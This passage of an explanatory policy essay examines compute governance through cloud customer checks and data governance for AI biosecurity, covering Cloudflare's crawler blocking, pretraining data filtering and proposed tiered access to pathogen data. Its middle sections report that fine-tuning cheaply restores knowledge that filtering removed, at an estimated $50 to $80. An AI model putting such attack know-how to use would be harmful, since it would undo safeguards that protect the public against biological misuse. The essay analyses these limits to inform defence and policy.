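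The narrower scheme would not cover an account like Shenzhen University's. Officials also wouldn't learn what a large customer was building, and Lu accepts that compute governance may become less useful as regulators receive less information. A regulator would still have to protect even a short list of customers carefully, because a competitor would pay well to know that a developer had just rented 100,000 chips for three months.

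A regulator under pressure to learn more might gradually ask providers for more information. The November 2026 rule already requires information beyond ownership and chip counts because it exempts recommender systems. A statute could limit this by listing the records providers must report and requiring a warrant for anything else.

### Who can afford the checks

Compliance tends to favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If an identity-checking department costs $5 million a year, it takes 5 percent of revenue at a cloud company with $100 million of sales and 0.005 percent at one with $100 billion. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describe most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. The 2024 proposal would have required small American cloud companies, as well as Amazon, to have customer-identification programmes.

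The burden on small and new providers would be much lighter if the duty applied only to large customers. A small host with no such customers would be exempt, and a newcomer like Volta, with a $10 billion contract from Anthropic, could easily afford to investigate Anthropic.

The largest cloud providers also keep customers by making it expensive to leave. Moving data in is free, but moving it out can cost thousands of dollars. Partly for this reason, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator would regulate cloud computing like electricity or water. Besides structural separation, it wants providers to treat customers neutrally and make it easy to move data and software to a competitor. It would also designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, limit ownership by foreign adversaries and require providers to check their customers. Cloud companies would therefore still be gatekeepers, but with limits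 on how they could use that power.

A neutrality rule would help most. If providers could refuse large customers only on grounds set out in law, they would find it harder to turn away a rival over invented concerns. Making it easier to switch providers would protect honest developers whose provider treated them badly, but it would also let a customer that had failed a check leave faster. If providers told each other which customers they had refused, those customers would gain little from switching, and honest developers could still be protected.

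### Fear of being cut off

Customers outside the US have to worry about the US government as well as the cloud company. In 2024 Allison and Triolo expected allied governments to be wary of a rule that let the US order a large cloud provider to drop an AI customer without explaining how the US had reached its decision. A group of French AI experts had warned President Macron that the American plan could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing other countries' development of AI. France already had security rules that, according to ITIF, effectively prevented American cloud companies from qualifying as "trusted".

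Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit raised the further worry that private companies may also have "kill switches", as Lawfare put it, and can use them on governments. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel under a programme called Nimbus, which The Decoder describes as a way to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft had no such contract. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google.

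On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

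Anthropic developed those models and was not a compute provider, so the episode doesn't show how a cloud company would respond to a similar order. But it does show that an official can cut many users off from a service by instructing one firm. An order to a cloud company could reach further by stopping a developer's training as well as its services, or by stopping anyone from running a downloaded model on the provider's machines.

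Better law could limit this power. Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information, while American cloud companies would only confirm that each developer had reported. A French company would then answer mainly to France. They also note doubts about the emergency-powers law behind the 2021 and 2023 orders, and say that overusing it could provoke a court challenge that would weaken American sanctions too. A new statute could require written reasons, set a time limit on each order and allow a quick appeal. But it would restrain the government only if officials couldn't use export controls or emergency powers to get around it.

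### Costs that better rules can't remove

Many of these problems depend on how lawmakers write the rules. They can avoid huge collections of passport scans, searches of customers' data and heavy burdens on small hosts by limiting the checks to very large customers and the reports to ownership and use. Separation or independent inspectors would reduce a provider's temptation to favour its own investments or hinder its rivals.

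No design removes the conflict between acting quickly and being fair. A customer with a very large cluster could pass 10²⁶ FLOP within two weeks, so a hearing that took a month would come too late. If the provider suspends the customer before the hearing, an innocent company bears the loss. A two-week suspension of 24,000 H100s would waste about $41 million of computing at Heim and Egan's 2023 prices. The government could compensate companies it had wrongly suspended, but then taxpayers would bear the cost, and officials might hesitate to order a suspension in a real emergency.

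Providers will also always earn money from the customers they are meant to police, including dangerous ones they wrongly accept. Those mistakes are easier to hide than wrongful refusals, because the customers who benefit from them won't complain. Regulators would have to look for them, for example by sending false applications to providers, much as brand owners placed test orders with illegal shops.

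Customers also have a reason to avoid depending on providers that can refuse them service. Foreign governments can pay for their own data centres, buy Chinese chips as they improve, or demand contracts that make a cut-off harder. Those responses take years and are expensive, so an occasional, well-explained refusal may not provoke many of them. Frequent refusals for changing political reasons probably would, and the US would then be able to cut off fewer dangerous customers.

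## Can data be controlled at bottlenecks too?

Checks on customers who rent thousands of chips don't cover AI models that need only a few. These include some of the models that most worry biosecurity researchers, such as ones that predict how a mutation will change a virus. Developers of these models hardly need a big cloud company, but they need data about viruses, and several researchers have proposed controlling that data instead.

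### What copying does to a bottleneck

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is easy to detect, withhold and count, and that few companies supply it. Most of this is less true of data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained the language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on 550 billion *tokens* of text. A token is a word or part of one and averages about four characters in English, so the text takes up roughly 2.2 terabytes. That fits on one hard drive, which is much easier to hide than a large cluster.

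A regulator could count the tokens exactly and still learn very little about what they contain, because a million tokens of recipes and a million tokens of virology give the same count.

The biggest difficulty in controlling data is withholding it, because people can copy it as easily as a published algorithm. Unlike a cloud company, which gets its machines back when it locks out a customer, a publisher can't take back data that somebody has already copied. Anyone with a copy can also pass it on, so a dataset that started with one owner can have thousands of suppliers a week after publication.

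How few suppliers there are at the start varies a lot between kinds of data.

### Blocking the crawlers that collect web pages

AI developers gather much of their text with crawlers, programs that fetch one web page after another. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, can block many of them because its network sits between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare (2025) says it handles traffic for about 20 percent of the web. Site owners have been able to block AI crawlers with one click since September 2024, and more than a million had done so by July 2025. But crawlers could still access a site if its owner did nothing, as CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) explains. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began asking the owner of every new site whether to allow AI crawlers, and letting them in only if the owner agreed.

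Websites could already ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a public file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the file. With Cloudflare's block, the network identifies the crawler requesting a page and doesn't send the page if the website's owner has blocked that kind of crawler. Identifying a crawler is easy when it gives its real name. If it poses as a person using a browser, Cloudflare has to recognise it by its behaviour.

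Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said in Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare* that the company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots by early December 2025. That is about 2.7 billion a day, well under 1 percent of the trillions of requests the network handles. Cloudflare turned crawlers away very often, but the count doesn't measure how much text AI developers went without, because one crawler may ask for the same page many times and its owner may already have an older copy.

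Google has been the hardest to block because it uses one crawler for both search and AI training. A site that blocked it would disappear from Google's search results. Prince said Google could see 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would end this advantage on September 15. From then on, a site that blocked AI training would also block the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for both purposes.

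Cloudflare softened the plan before it took effect. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new setting that blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but lets the three mixed crawlers in for search. Cloudflare adds a line to the site's robots.txt asking these three not to use the pages for training. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple honour such requests and that Microsoft plans to do so from early 2027. The setting therefore relies on voluntary compliance by the companies that websites most depend on. Owners can still block all three crawlers, but they would lose the search traffic these bring.

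Rijo also reports that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. If those sites are typical of the fifth of the web that Cloudflare handles, the block covers about 3.4 percent of the web (0.17 × 0.20). Other sites have their own defences, and the sites that block training probably include many of the publishers with the most valuable text.

None of these controls was designed for safety. Cloudflare wants to let publishers charge for their work, and a newspaper that sells its archive has no particular reason to ask what the buyer's model will be able to do. A university that publishes virology papers usually wants as many readers as possible.

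### Deleting a dataset or a model

Many developers don't crawl the web themselves. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, regularly copies billions of pages and lets anyone download them. O'Brien and colleagues took their text largely from a dataset built from Common Crawl's collections. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, is another common starting point.

A site owner who blocks Common Crawl's crawler can keep new pages out of future collections, but pages already collected remain in earlier collections and in every copy developers have made. Hugging Face can delete a dataset or let its owner approve each person who wants it. For example, researchers had to apply for access to a collection of 24,453 biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used in their tests. The owner can check applicants before they download the file but has no control over it afterwards.

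The German non-profit LAION published a list of more than 5 billion links to images, with captions, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the following August, but it couldn't delete other people's copies or change the models they had already trained.

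Removal can still make a dataset harder to find, and a record of approved downloads would give investigators a list of suspects after a leak. The same limits apply to models with published weights.

### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

Restricting data is worthwhile only if a model trained without it is less dangerous. In the best test of this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed documents related to biological weapons from the training text of some.

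The filter started from a list of technical terms that an AI model had extracted from the 24,453 biology documents. About 8.4 percent of the training documents contained two or more of the terms. The strict version of the filter removed them all. A looser version, used in the last stage of training, kept those that a small language model classified as harmless. The looser filter used less than 1 percent as much compute as the training.

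The researchers then tested the models on subjects such as dual-use virology. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

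Next they tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the biology documents. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

That is a big improvement but still a small obstacle, because the 305 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the original training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the attacker's real problem would be finding good data. The biology collection, together with related datasets and test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker wouldn't need the test questions, and could probably collect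 published papers far more cheaply with today's AI tools.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, because the model could read the passage and answer well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

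The test measured knowledge of facts, which is not enough to make a weapon, and the models were weak even for their size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising, but expensive and error-prone on huge datasets. Filtering seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow kinds of behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents their filter had removed. Any developer that filters well ends up with a similar collection and has to guard it, because an attacker would want it for fine-tuning.

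### Later tests on larger and smaller models

Later experiments have still used models with no more than 6.9 billion weights, but they have compared models of different sizes. Maiwald and colleagues cite two on language models, one with up to 1.8 billion weights and one with up to 5 billion. In both, filtering took more away from the larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same with protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights. They measured how closely a model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest when the models were trained on all the data, but by only 0.071 when the virus data was filtered out. The filter made almost no difference for other proteins.

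The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the correlation hardly changed for the influenza family. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. This took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a four-millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold at which Heim and Egan propose that a cloud company check its customer.

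A test on language models gave a similar result, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with extra training that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. In a model of about 1 billion weights, training on 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of one book, undid the effect of filtering alone. Undoing the combination took 2.09 million tokens, or about twenty books.

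In all these tests the attacker already had the data. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on the others, so an attacker who can't get the data is in a much worse position. Developers can't keep it from attackers by filtering their own training data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that if the data is still on the web, somebody else can add it back. This has already happened with Evo 2, a model of genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but other scientists fine-tuned it on human viruses, and it became better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity.

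### Grading access to data about viruses

In 2025, more than 100 researchers at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering endorsed controls on data that could help people misuse AI for biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, including Pannu, 2026) develops these controls into a five-level system.

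| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who uses it |
| 2 | What lets animal viruses jump between species or escape detection | Users with a verified identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist drugs and immunity | Approved uses, with the data in a secure environment |
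| 4 | Changes that make likely pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | As for level 3, with screening beforehand |

The rules would apply only to new data. Existing virus genomes cannot be recalled, because the main American, European and Japanese databases copy one another's entries every day and anyone can download them.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to write the rules. The scientist in charge of an experiment would classify its data before collecting any. A local or regional committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, the board would take the most worrying cases, and scientists could appeal. The rules would cover private laboratories too, avoiding the gap in the federal rules on DNA orders. If Congress didn't act, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which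 funds much of American biology, could write a first version. Bloomfield and colleagues would still prefer an independent board, because a funding agency may not be objective about the research it pays for.

At the upper levels, scientists would send their programs to the data rather than download it. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and could refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the most dangerous material. Health researchers in England already study patients' records in a similar way. Keeping the data in one place matters because every copy could leak. If 200 laboratories each had a copy and a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that none did would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. For a single site with the same risk, it would be 99 percent. Training large models there would take many chips, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest partnerships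 with large cloud companies, which might end up guarding the data as well as the machines.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines an obvious danger, that controls would slow the response to an epidemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant. Chinese scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, when officials had confirmed only a few dozen cases. A genome alone would have been at level 1, so registered scientists could still have got it quickly. Measurements of how the virus spread would have been at level 3, where a slow committee could have done real harm.

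The system also assumes that AI models need both a virus's genome and measurements of what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models get good at this, they will need only data that is already public. Jaime Yassif of NTI considers it an open question whether controls should cover only human pathogens or much more of biology. Broader controls would hold up more ordinary research.

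Where the data is already public, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading access to the AI tools instead. That can work for a tool whose developer hasn't published the weights.

### The American rule on bulk personal data

The US already controls some transfers of data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has banned or restricted deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. It covers, for example, the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices or the health records of more than 10,000 people. The rule is meant to stop those governments from using the data to spy on Americans, blackmail them or track soldiers and officials, including with AI.

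The rule can be enforced at a bottleneck because data brokers and hospitals hold the records privately and transfer them under contracts. The government can find deals that break the rule and punish the known companies that made them. The rule doesn't apply to personal data that is already lawfully public, or to data about pathogens.

### Which data has a bottleneck

| Data | Who could refuse it | Ways around a refusal |
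|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Site owners, helped by companies such as Cloudflare | Old copies, mixed search crawlers, disguised crawlers |
| Published datasets and model weights | The host, for its own copy | Any earlier download |
| Existing virus genomes | Hardly anyone | Databases in other countries, earlier downloads |
| Private personal records | The company or hospital that holds them | Theft, or a middleman who hides the buyer |
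| New measurements of what makes a virus dangerous | The laboratory that made them | Theft, or repeating the experiments |

Only the last two have a real bottleneck. The one for new virus data may be quite narrow. Few laboratories can safely do the experiments, and most of the high-level data is in the US, according to the notes to a podcast interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. Repeating the work elsewhere takes money, skill and often synthetic DNA, which a supplier might refuse to sell. A hostile government could still repeat it, so other countries with advanced laboratories would need similar rules.

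These controls would help most with the models that compute controls are least likely to catch, since no cloud company is going to notice an $80 job. They would do little about a frontier language model, because its developer can draw on most of the public web and losing a few thousand restricted files would make little difference. Data controls also have to start earlier. A compute provider can cut off a customer halfway through a training run, but a laboratory can keep its results from attackers only until it publishes them. The US has long encouraged federally funded scientists to share their data, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes, although the guidance makes exceptions for sensitive information. Scientists would therefore need to know about any restriction before they upload their results.
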